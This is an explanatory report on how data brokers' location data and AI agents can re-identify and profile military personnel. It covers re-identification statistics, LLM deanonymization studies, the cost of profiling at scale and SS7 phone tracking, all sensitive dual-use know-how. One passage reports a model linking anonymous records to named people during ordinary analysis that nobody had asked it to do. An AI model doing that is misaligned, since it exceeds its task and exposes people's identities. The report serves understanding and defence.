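A phone on a base may belong to a soldier, but it could also belong to a civilian employee, a contractor, a visitor or a soldier's child. A buyer also can't reliably estimate a garrison's strength from 189 devices, because the sample covers only phones that supplied data to this chain of companies, and one person may carry two.

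The data was also several months old when the reporters published their findings. They worked from the free sample, so they did not test the broker's claims about the quality of its live feed. Old location data can still show where someone lives and which bar they like, but striking or following a moving unit would require much fresher data.

Datastream's lawyer called the reporters' analysis reckless and misleading, and said the company had obtained the data lawfully. Datastream told Wyden's office that the data came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising company. Eskimi denied supplying the data or having any commercial relationship with Datastream. CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* treats the sale by a Lithuanian company as established, but Eskimi's denial leaves the matter unresolved.

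The reporters could not determine which apps had collected the locations in the sample, so a commander who read their findings would not know which apps to tell troops to delete. The German defence ministry told the reporters that every member of its armed forces was very likely exposed to this risk, at work and in private, like every other mobile phone user.

### How a list differs from location data

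A buyer can learn from a military list who serves, where they live, and perhaps whether they have debts or children. The list does not change after the sale, so if a sergeant on it deploys to the Gulf the following week, the buyer will not find out from the list. Location data can show that a phone has moved from its usual base to another, but not whose phone it is.

The prices are hard to compare. Duke paid a fixed sum for each person the brokers described as having some connection to the military. Datastream charged by the month for a feed of overwhelmingly civilian data, and the buyer would have to pick out the phones of interest by the places they visited. The feed is cheap for an intelligence service that wants to watch many bases but expensive for a criminal who wants 50 email addresses.

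The difference also affects how a responsible broker can protect service members. A company that sells lists can stop offering an "active duty" category, but one that sells locations may not know which phones belong to soldiers, so it can only remove data from certain places, as Broker 9 said it did. The rest of a soldier's day stays in the data, including the drive to work and the nights at home, and a phone that disappears near the same base every weekday morning still suggests that its owner works there. Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members’ Data for Pennies, Study Finds* reports that one seller would not provide data from inside a base but would sell data about people visiting facilities. Sherman called it "ridiculous" to think that this would protect service members.

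Brokers can also combine lists of named people with location data. Broker 8 told the Duke team that if they supplied a list bought from another company, it would add habits and interests inferred from GPS data, but not the coordinates themselves. The researchers took this to mean that the broker could match its supposedly anonymous device identifiers to names.

### Has the market changed since the Duke study?

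Location data was still easy to obtain in 2025. The newest free sample used in Netzpolitik's investigation of EU and NATO staff dated from July 2025, a year after the first German reports on the industry, according to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*. Reporters for the French television programme L'Œil du 20 heures also got a free sample, with more than a billion GPS points from across France. Full access costs a few thousand euros a month, according to nachrichten.fr's *TrackingFiles*. Datastream's price was $14,000, but its data covered phones from around the world, so the lower figure does not show that prices have fallen.

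The data also covers active war zones. In a documentary that DW broadcast in April 2026, soldiers at the Ukrainian front recognised their own positions in data records. Because they already knew where they had been, they could judge the data better than a reporter could from a map. This does not show that Russian forces had the same records, or had them in time to use them.

Duke's prices for named lists date from 2023 or earlier. Later investigations concerned location data, so they do not show whether Brokers 3, 4 and 6 would still sell lists to a stranger. The United States has since restricted some sales of personal data to foreign adversaries, which may have made brokers more wary of a buyer with a .asia domain. Brokers would find an American front company harder to spot, but Duke's researchers did not try one.

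## How is an anonymous record tied to a named service member?

A buyer can join a broker's list of names to nameless location data through a detail that both contain, such as a home address. The buyer can also start from an outside observation, such as a news photograph of a known officer at an airport on a particular afternoon, and look for devices that were there at the time. Even if only one device fits everything the buyer knows, that does not prove whose it is. Many of the best-known figures on re-identification measure only how often the known details fit a single record.

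### How few observations single out a phone

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how easily people could be singled out in 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's location by the hour and to the nearest mast. The researchers took a few points from one person's record, each consisting of a place and a time, and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

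*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that the share of people whom a few location points single out falls slowly as a dataset grows. Critics had argued that people look unique only because the datasets are small, and one had estimated that four points would single out just 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. In call records from a million people, three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. The paper's model predicted that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The paper also derived a lower bound of 22%, which assumes less about how people move.

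Two location points are sometimes enough to single out a person. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied 100,000 phone users in Japan and found that one point singled out about 13% of them and two points about 97%. Someone who knew only the areas where a person lived and worked could single out 68%, and knowing one more place the person regularly visited raised this to 91%. In Shenzhen, China, by contrast, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that extra points barely helped. Only 37% of the city's mobile users made frequent calls, compared with 80% in the United States, and people who rarely use their phones leave fewer points to match.

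Naming people has proved harder than singling them out. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy*, a 2018 survey, describes a test of seven leading methods for matching movement records. The best method identified about 20% of people. In an older experiment, the researcher John Krumm worked out where 172 drivers lived, looked up the addresses in a telephone directory, and was able to name nine of the drivers.

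### What happens as the crowd grows

An identification method that works on 100 people may fail on a million, because more people in a larger crowd share the same clues. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) models how quickly the success rate falls as the population grows. Its measure of success is correctness, written κ. If four people share the same clues, a guess among them has a one-in-four chance of being right, and κ is the average of that chance over all n people in the population.

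The answer depends on the sizes of the groups of lookalikes. The researchers modelled these with a Pitman-Yor process, a statistical tool for data in which a few groups are large and many are tiny. This gave them a formula for the expected correctness:

κ(n) = 1/(nd) × [ Γ(1 + α) Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) Γ(n + α)) − α ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The parameters d and α determine the group sizes. When n is very large, κ shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(d−1). A population ten times larger then reduces κ by about a fifth if d is 0.9 and by about two-thirds if d is 0.5.

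Rocher and colleagues translated d and α into two quantities that are easier to interpret. Entropy, h, is the average amount of information in the clues. Tail complexity, γ, is higher when many people have rare combinations of clues while others share common ones. Writing ψ for the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of Γ, the conversion is:

h = ψ(α + 1) − ψ(1 − d)

γ = [ψ(1) − ψ(1 − d)] / h

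Dividing this h by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to bits. Because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than eight billion people, a popular rule of thumb is that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth. The rule depends on every combination of answers being equally common. With 40 bits, κ for the world's population is 99% if γ is 0 and 45% if γ is 1.

An analyst can fit the formula's two parameters to results from a small test and extrapolate to larger groups. For example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 curves drawn from census records, browser settings, phone calls, shopping, GPS traces, faces and other data. For populations ten times larger than the test, its typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching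 on fixed attributes, 3.6 for matching a few points from a long record, and 10.2 for machine learning. The machine-learning error rose to 18.3 points for populations 100 times larger, so forecasts from very small tests are less reliable.

Recognising authors by their writing style worked well in small groups, but accuracy fell quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. By contrast, a face recognition system would still pick the right person from one photograph 62% of the time in a gallery of everyone on Earth.

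An adversary interested in the armed forces can often reduce the number of records it has to tell apart. In a sample of 11 million identifiers, reporters found 189 devices inside a German military installation, so they would only have to distinguish those 189 from one another.

### How many devices fit by chance?

A simple calculation shows how clues narrow a search. All the figures in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose an adversary has data on ten million devices and knows three things about a target. One device in 1,000 spends its nights in the target's town, one in 500 spends its weekdays at the target's base, and one in 50 disappeared from its usual area in the month the target deployed. If the clues are independent, the expected number of devices that fit all three by chance is the population multiplied by each share:

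10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/50 = 0.4

There is then about a 67% chance that no device other than the target's matches. If the target's phone is in the data, an adversary who picks at random among the matching devices will be right about 82% of the time.

However, the target's phone may not be in the data. *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data* (Verma, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) used commercial data from four American metropolitan areas, in which the number of devices ranged from 8% to 38% of the local population. If the target's phone has a one-in-five chance of being in the data, the adversary can expect 0.2 correct matches and 0.4 false ones, so about two-thirds of the matches will be wrong.

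Real clues are also rarely independent, and this matters even more for soldiers because people who work at a base tend to live nearby and members of a unit deploy together. In the example, 10,000 devices spend their nights in the town. If a fifth of them also go to the base, and half of those disappear when the unit deploys, the adversary has found the unit but can't tell who is who among the 1,000 devices that fit all three clues. If the clues were independent, the expected number would be 0.4.

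Farzanehfar and colleagues found the same effect in civilian data. When they replaced the places in each person's record with random ones, their model overestimated how unique people were. Their lower bound also assumes that people's movements are independent, which is reasonable for a country's population but not for a ship's crew.

To tell members of a unit apart, an adversary needs clues that differ from person to person, such as a house off base or a child's school. Service members who live in barracks and rarely leave the base provide fewer of these clues.

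### Why a good classifier can still be wrong half the time

An adversary may instead want to find service members in general. Suppose that 10,000 of a million devices belong to service members, and that a classifier flags 90% of those devices and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 9,000 devices that belong to service members and 9,900 that don't. Only about 48% of the flagged devices belong to service members, even though the classifier labels about 99% of all devices correctly.

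If a second signal of the same quality is independent of the first, it keeps 8,100 of the service members but only 99 of the civilians, so about 99% of the remaining devices belong to service members. But the two signals together miss 19% of the service members.

Two signals would work less well if both came from spending time near a base, because a cleaner or contractor who triggers one is likely to trigger the other. If the second signal also flags half of the wrongly flagged civilians, only 62% of the devices flagged by both belong to service members.

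How often a flag is correct also depends on where the adversary looks. In a region where one device in 1,000 belongs to a service member, a flag from the first classifier would be correct about 8% of the time. Inside a base where half the devices belong to service members, it would be correct about 99% of the time.

### What machine learning does

Statisticians call matching records about the same person "record linkage." *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) traces the systematic study of it to Fellegi and Sunter, who wanted to merge incomplete databases in the 1960s. In their approach, agreement on a detail counts for more if it is much more common between records of the same person than between records of different people. Agreement on a rare surname is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on sex.

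The classifier example uses the same arithmetic. Service members trigger the signal 90 times as often as civilians, so each flag multiplies the odds by 90. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 90 to 99 after one flag and 8,100 to 99 after two.

Older systems needed people to decide which fields to compare. Machine learning models can learn what makes two records similar from examples that belong to the same person. *Correlation-Attention Masked Temporal Transformer for User Identity Linkage Using Heterogeneous Mobility Data* (2025) presents a model that links users' check-ins across Twitter, Foursquare and Facebook. Such a match could connect an anonymous account to one that displays a name.

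Matching is more powerful when it works across records from different days. In *Expanding the attack surface*, Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) trained a model on call records from half a million people. The model compared five weeks of a person's records with summaries of people's habits over a different ten weeks. It ranked the right person first 79% of the time and in the top ten 93% of the time.

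The model also estimated how likely each match was to be right. About 5% of the matches it rated more than 95% likely were wrong, so an adversary could discard the less certain ones. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each extra week between the two periods. When the researchers shifted locations at random by an average of 600 metres, accuracy fell only to 71%.

These results suggest that resetting an advertising ID offers little protection to someone whose routine stays the same. They do not show how well the model would recognise a soldier after a posting abroad, which changes home, workplace and routine at once. The main test also assumed that the target was in the dataset.

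Removing the device identifier makes the task harder, but how much harder varies widely. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) took separate trips without user IDs and tried to regroup them by person. They then assumed that an attacker knew four points from a target's trips and scored how well the attacker could recover the target's other trips. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed trips and wrongly included ones. The median was 0.72 for a group in Berlin, mostly students, and 0.28 for a group in Beijing.

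Some people were much easier to follow than the median person. For the most vulnerable quarter of the Berlin group, the method recovered 86% of trips, and only 4% of the trips it assigned to a person belonged to someone else. In Beijing, the figures were 66% and 23%. People who often went to places that few others visited tended to be more exposed, although the evidence was clearer in Beijing. Cutting off the ends of trips, as Strava's hidden zones do, lowered the median score in Berlin but not in Beijing.

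### Guessing occupations and relationships

Brokers also use software to infer people's occupations, and advertisers have found the results disappointing. *How effective is third-party consumer profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 audience categories from 19 brokers and found that they were often inaccurate. A later paper, *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* (Neumann and Tucker), studied one occupational group, people who make decisions about buying IT. Neumann told AMI, an Australian marketing organisation, that categories inferred from browsers and internet addresses did no better than random targeting, and sometimes worse. Lists of named people did better than random.

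Soldiers may be easier to classify than IT managers, because few civilians spend every weekday on a military base. But none of these studies tested a classifier for military occupations, so the 90% in the example above may not be typical.

Location data can also suggest relationships. Two phones that spend every night at the same address probably belong to one household, while a group of phones that leaves a base together and reappears abroad may belong to one unit. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite research that inferred friendships from location data, but did not test this themselves. An analyst could mistake neighbours for relatives, since phones in two flats in the same building can appear to be in the same place.

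Patterns of contact can identify people too. Rocher and colleagues examined a method that recognises a phone from the other phones it interacts with. Its accuracy fell quickly once the population exceeded about 100 to 1,000, so it suits a single unit better than a whole army.

### Where commercial data falls short

Researchers usually test matching methods on better data than a broker sells. *Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference* (2024), a study of Boston, points out that phones restrict what apps do in the background and that some users refuse to share their location continuously. Data quality also varied between population groups, so a method that works on one group may fail on another.

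Averages can hide this problem because most devices in commercial data have very few points, and a small number of busy ones raise the average. For example, the German broker sample averaged between five and eleven points a day for each identifier, similar to the seven a day per person (about 51 a week) in the call records from Tournier and de Montjoye's study.

Even finding where a phone's user lives can be difficult. Verma and colleagues compared five methods, most of which rely on where the phone is at night. In a dataset from Baton Rouge, Louisiana, 87% of devices had fewer than 50 location points per night, and accuracy generally declined as the data became sparser. The simplest method averaged all of a phone's night-time positions, which can place the home somewhere the person never visited.

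When the researchers applied that method to the first and second halves of March 2020, it put only 47% of users in the same census tract both times, though some may have moved because of the pandemic. The researchers had no list of true addresses, so they judged the methods by indirect signs, such as whether the supposed homes were in residential areas. Night shifts, such as those worked by guards and aircraft maintenance crews, would also cause errors.

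Databases that start from an internet address are less reliable still. CIMM's *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) reports that in tests by Truthset, a company that measures data quality, links from internet addresses to postal addresses were right only 13% of the time, and links to email addresses 16%. Links from email to postal addresses were right 51% of the time, but the demographic information attached to them was only 43% accurate. Multiplying these two figures leaves about 21% of people correctly matched and described. PPC Land's *IP based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times Adstra study finds* notes that Truthset benefits commercially when advertisers worry about accuracy. A buyer with precise GPS points can avoid these links by starting from the phone's overnight location.

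In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether an automated system could identify people from location data. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial location data around their real homes and workplaces. The system then searched public sources for their names. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly.

Those 18 successes are 95% of the names the system gave, 72% of the 25 people whom the researchers judged identifiable, and 42% of all participants. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), which tested the anonymity of web search records, also calculated its success rate with several denominators. An adversary can use the share of names that were correct to judge how far to trust a match, while the share of all participants is closer to an ordinary person's risk.

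The Swiss rates may not apply to soldiers. The system could use a national register of buildings, the sample was small, and the artificial data had clear home and work locations, which many devices in a broker's files lack. The system made its one false identification by linking the wrong person to an address. Shared housing was a common obstacle, because even a correct address does not show which resident owns the phone. A sergeant who rents a house off base is easier to name by this method than a recruit who shares a barracks with hundreds of others.

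## What do language models and AI agents add?

Advertising IDs, times and street addresses fit into tables, and the methods for matching them are decades old. Until recently, a person had to read or look at material that doesn't fit into a table, such as a sailor's post about a delayed homecoming or a photo taken outside a mess hall. Even a large intelligence service could therefore review only as much of it as its analysts had time for.

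A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions about new text. Multimodal models also accept images. An AI agent is a model that works in steps, for instance by searching the web and using the results to decide what to look up next.

Language models and AI agents can read unstructured posts and pictures, infer facts the author never stated, and link one person's accounts across different sites. They cost so little to run that an adversary no longer has to pick a few important targets. Robin Staab and colleagues had shown by 2023 that language models could infer location, occupation and income from Reddit posts. Later experiments have tested how much of an investigator's job a machine can do.

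### Reading posts and profiles

In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) built a system that turns a person's LinkedIn and Facebook pages into a structured profile. They tested it on 14 consenting cybersecurity professionals, who marked each item, such as a job, degree or place visited, as correct, incorrect or missing. About 98% of the items the system extracted were correct, and it found about 97% of the items it should have found.

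Two older techniques did much worse on the same pages. One looked for text with a fixed pattern, such as dates, and found 23% of the items. The other recognised names of people, places and organisations and found 73% of the items, but about 90% of what it returned was wrong. The older software could find a year on a page but could not tell whether it was the year someone graduated or the year they changed jobs.

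The new system performed poorly on long records. One participant's unusually full profile accounted for 20 of the 25 items the system missed.

### Inferring what nobody stated

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to profile 250 real Reddit users from their ordinary conversation. The agents read about 860 posts per user and produced an average of 86 personal attributes for each. One user's worry about fitting into a small sports car, for example, gave the system a clue to his height. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier such as a name.

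Nobody knew these Reddit users' true attributes, so two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferred attributes by hand. They agreed with every high-confidence inference, and those were 98% of the total. Their agreement shows that the inferences seemed reasonable to a careful reader, but not that they were true. On 300 synthetic users, whose attributes were known, the best model got occupation right 97.5% of the time, age 85% and income 79%.

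An adversary interested in the armed forces would care most about occupation. However, posts written to fit an invented user's stated job may contain clearer clues to that job than a real person's posts would.

Several posts together often reveal personal details that no single post does. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 50 synthetic users with 1,569 images, modelled on patterns in real accounts. They designed the posts so that 63% of the exposed attributes could be inferred only by combining several posts. Their AI agent for inferring these attributes scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best existing method, on a scale where 1 means recovering every exposed attribute in full detail. Its advantage was largest on the attributes spread across posts.

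Casoria and Romano's participants gave a rating of 4.73 out of 5 to the system's inferences about them, including how much access they had inside their organisations. This score is probably too high, because people may readily agree with a plausible description of themselves.

There is a more general problem with accuracy scores. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, points out that a system can be right about someone without learning anything from their posts. He splits accuracy into three parts:

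accuracy = L × R + G

L is the share of questions that can be answered from the public record, R is the share of those answers that the system reads correctly, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. About 17% of the US active-duty force are women, so a program that labelled every service member a man would be right about 83% of the time without reading any of the record.

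Al Ameen tested six systems, four of them language models, on 128 questions about each of 16 synthetic companies. For 56 of the questions, no system gave a correct answer about any company. Giving the most common answer to each question would have earned most of every system's score. Such guessing mattered even more in a second test on 16 synthetic people. Companies and individuals with richer public records would give the models more to find, but studies that report only accuracy probably overstate how much people's posts reveal.

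### Linking accounts to people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of account linking. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent identified 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer in most other cases.

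In two smaller tests, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of the Reddit users. It also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic published. The researchers judged nine of its answers correct and two wrong, but could not be certain.

The Hacker News users were easier targets than most because they linked to their CVs and were not trying to hide. Someone who uses a pseudonym carefully would leave fewer clues. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their error rates are more likely than their success rates to hold for other people.

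The researchers also tested matching without web searches. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set it to answer only when very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

Two accounts are much easier to match when their posts have more details in common. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, 90% of the system's answers were right. It matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A soldier who mentions an assignment once is therefore much harder to match than one who has discussed the same deployments, courses and hobbies on two sites for years.

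Most of these tests assumed that the target was in the pool. If many targets have no account there, more of the matches will be false, just as they are when a target's phone is missing from a broker's location data. A system can compensate by answering less often. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers right.

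Language models help less when the data is already tidy. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users. With eight slightly inaccurate film ratings per person, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 99.0% and the older method 98.8%. With two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53%.

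The same team gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They had picked histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

In a separate controlled test, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though its task was ordinary analysis and nobody had asked it to identify anyone. A company that uses an agent to analyse supposedly anonymous data could therefore identify people by accident.

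### Finding where a photo was taken

AI models can estimate where a photo was taken from the road signs, plants and roofs in it, even if the GPS coordinates have been removed from the file. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and 268 people with no special training on 500 photos taken in California, including selfies and pictures of homes. Most of the models did better than the people. With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 came within 564 metres of the correct location in 22% of cases.

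*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested geolocation on 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. The best system placed 26% of the photos within one kilometre of their true location and 58% within 25 kilometres. Small, distinctive details mattered most for precise answers. Altering a few of them cut the share placed within one kilometre to 4%, though the photos still looked similar.

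An error of 25 kilometres is too large to locate a house, but it may be small enough to identify a military base if an adversary already believes that the photo shows one, because there may be only a few dozen bases to choose between.

The best human players still outscore AI models at GeoGuessr, a game in which people work out where a street-level image was taken. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world championships. The best model averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of about 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 kilometres. The comparison was uneven because the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

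Georgia Tech (2026) reported another test in which the best model was right 90% of the time and a team of expert players 96%. The models' explanations were often vague or included details not in the picture, so they could mislead an analyst who relied on them to check the answers.

Newer models are not always better at identifying where a photo was taken. Bellingcat tested 24 models on travel photos, and GIJN reports that GPT-5 was a considerable step down from earlier ones. Some models in Mao and colleagues' test scored poorly mainly because they often declined to guess, though they were accurate when they answered.

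### What 10,000 profiles cost

An analyst who needs 30 minutes to read someone's public posts and write a profile would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to profile 10,000 people. At an illustrative $50 an hour, that work would cost $250,000. The table scales up the costs the researchers reported for their systems.

| Study | Task | Test data | Cost of one | Cost of 10,000 |
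|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casoria and Romano | Profile from two social networks | 14 real volunteers | $0.14–0.18 | $1,400–1,800 |
| Du and colleagues | Profile from posts | 220 real Twitter users | $0.59 | $5,900 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Name behind an account | 338 real users, identifiers removed | $1–4 | $10,000–40,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | Location of one photo | 525 real photos | $0.17 | $1,700 |

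Du and colleagues' system took about 30 seconds per person, so processing 10,000 people one after another would take three and a half days. Casoria and Romano's system took about eight and a half minutes per person, or 59 days for 10,000 people. An adversary could shorten these times by running many copies at once.

These figures leave out the cost of building the systems and getting past the limits that websites place on automated collection. They also leave out the time needed to check the results. If Lermen and colleagues' results held for 10,000 similar people, the agent would produce about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones, with no indication of which were wrong. Checking each name for five minutes would take more than 600 hours. That is still far less than 5,000 hours, and an adversary who only wants to send emails may not bother to check.

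Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the lower price. An intelligence service could always pay someone to spend a day investigating an admiral. At 16 cents a profile, it can also profile every sergeant and then decide who is interesting.

None of these studies sampled military personnel as a group, although some of the Reddit users may have served. Soldiers could be easier to profile than other people, because ranks, units and postings are distinctive and follow known patterns. They could also be harder to profile if they obey orders about what not to post.

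### What Chinese companies sell

During the 2026 war with Iran, several Chinese companies publicised their use of AI to follow American forces. The best known is MizarVision, a private company founded in Hangzhou in 2021. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, the company holds a certificate required to supply the Chinese military. Images attributed to MizarVision showed the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and two American carrier groups in transit.

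MizarVision does not disclose its sources, but they appear to include satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. The company claims it can track American missiles being transported in the Asia-Pacific region "in real time". Someone in China's private defence industry who knows the platform told the newspaper that it had no real-time access to American satellite images. The published pictures show that the company can find and label aircraft, but not how often it makes mistakes or how quickly it works.

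Jing'an Technology, also from Hangzhou, published what it said was a recording of two American stealth bombers communicating, and later deleted it. American officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese companies could penetrate such communications. Some analysts also noted that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president had surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the build-up months in advance.

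In May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned the Chinese company MizarVision. An editorial by the US government broadcaster VOA says the company's offence was publishing images of American military activity, and accuses another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, of providing satellite imagery to Iran. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) alleges that such imagery enabled Iranian strikes, but it focuses on the images and does not claim that AI analysis was decisive.

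These reports concern ships, aircraft and bases. A satellite image of a parked tanker aircraft does not reveal who flies it, and nothing in the reports shows that MizarVision or Jing'an profiles individual service members.

In 2020, journalists in several countries described a leaked database from Zhenhua Data, a company in Shenzhen, with entries on about 2.4 million people. The Washington Post reported that these included American naval officers. Much of the material came from social media and other public sources, and the company said it had only compiled public data. The database shows that a Chinese company was collecting profiles of foreign officers before modern language models existed, but it doesn't show that the Chinese military used those profiles.

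In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that they said used AI for propaganda. According to the documents, the company had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures. GoLaxy denied targeting American officials. The documents are evidence of interest in profiling Americans, but only weak evidence of interest in profiling soldiers, who are less visible than politicians.

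AI companies sometimes see signs of surveillance in their customers' requests. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool appeared to run on another company's model. Reports like this cover only the use of a company's own products, so an intelligence service that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers will not appear in them.

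### Is the data the real hazard?

Several of the experiments support one objection to worrying about AI, which is that a model can't reveal what nobody recorded. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on images from South Korea, and the best one placed only 3.5% within 100 metres from the picture alone. Adding captions with strong clues made more difference than the choice of model, raising the share that the weaker model LLaMA placed within 20 kilometres from 28% to 83%.

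The US government has also asked private satellite companies to limit the distribution of images because Iran could use them to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Withholding images hinders both human analysts and AI.

But the objection doesn't explain the Hacker News result. Both methods had access to the same public profiles, but one found 45% of the accounts and the other almost none. For years those profiles were safe in practice because linking them took too much work. A soldier's old posts can therefore become more revealing even if the soldier never posts again.

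The objection is stronger as advice about defence. Deleting a post protects against every model that hasn't already collected it, whereas restricting one company's model leaves the others available. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of misuse, because each step looks like an innocent request to summarise or compare text.

### Who gains most?

Sherman argues that capable states can do the most damage with open and commercial data. Besides access, he says, an adversary needs money and storage to acquire the data, computing power to process it, people who understand what it means, and a way to turn it into decisions. He warns that policies designed mainly to stop hobbyists and criminals will fail to protect national security.

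The experiments weaken part of this argument. Broker 6 in the Duke study claimed to have 107,000 active-duty service members on file. Profiling all of them at 16 cents each would cost about $17,000, which a criminal gang or a small militant group could afford. Casoria and Romano make the same point about attackers with few resources.

Other parts of the work have not become easier to the same degree. Someone still has to notice that a particular sergeant maintains a scarce type of radar, check that the profile describes the right person, and get the information to a commander while it is still true. States can also add stolen personnel files and intercepted messages, which the researchers did not have. i24NEWS reports that the United States imposed sanctions on an Iranian organisation, Dadenegar Startup Studio, for using Chinese commercial satellite images to support targeting and assess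 damage. Iran evidently had recipients for the images and forces that could act on the results.

Cheap profiling probably makes the biggest difference to groups that could not profile people before. Sherman's argument is more convincing for military operations, because a group that can afford 100,000 profiles may still lack missiles, recruiters and a reliable way to identify the 50 profiles that matter.

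## Have adversaries used this data to find and attack troops?

On 14 April 2026, about six weeks after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, US Central Command told Senator Ron Wyden's office, in reply to written questions, that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" American personnel in the region. Wyden and 13 other members of Congress made the reply public in May and described it as the first official confirmation from an active war zone.

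### What Central Command confirmed

According to the full answer, which Senator Ron Wyden's office released, a unit called the Threat Fusion Cell identified and tracked the threats and warned the staff responsible for protecting troops. Central Command also sent them assessments of how adversaries could use location data for targeting, so it evidently took the reports seriously.

But Central Command did not name an adversary, dataset or seller. It did not give the number or dates of the reports, or connect any of them to an attack. The phrase "target or surveil" could describe a militia choosing a building to bomb or an intelligence officer watching which phones leave a base at the weekend. Satter reported that the lawmakers tried and failed to get more information from military officials.

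Members of Congress have since overstated Central Command's answer. In September, Wyden and Harrigan (2026) wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general that Central Command had confirmed that adversaries "have used" location data to target troops. Central Command had confirmed only that it received reports of this, and it did not say how reliable they were. Its answer is official evidence that adversaries exploited the data, but nobody outside the government can check it, and it does not show whether the exploitation had any effect.

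### Phone tracking in the Gulf and Iraqi Kurdistan

*US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (Financial Times, July 2026) gave more detail, describing two kinds of tracking, only one of which involved consumer data.

The better-documented kind exploits the way phone networks cooperate. When a phone goes abroad, its home network needs to know which foreign network it has joined so that calls can reach it. Operators exchange this information through a signalling system called SS7, which 2G and 3G networks still use. Engineers designed SS7 for operators that trusted one another, so a network may tell another operator roughly where a phone is without checking the reason for the request. Iranian operators can send such requests because they have roaming agreements across the Gulf.

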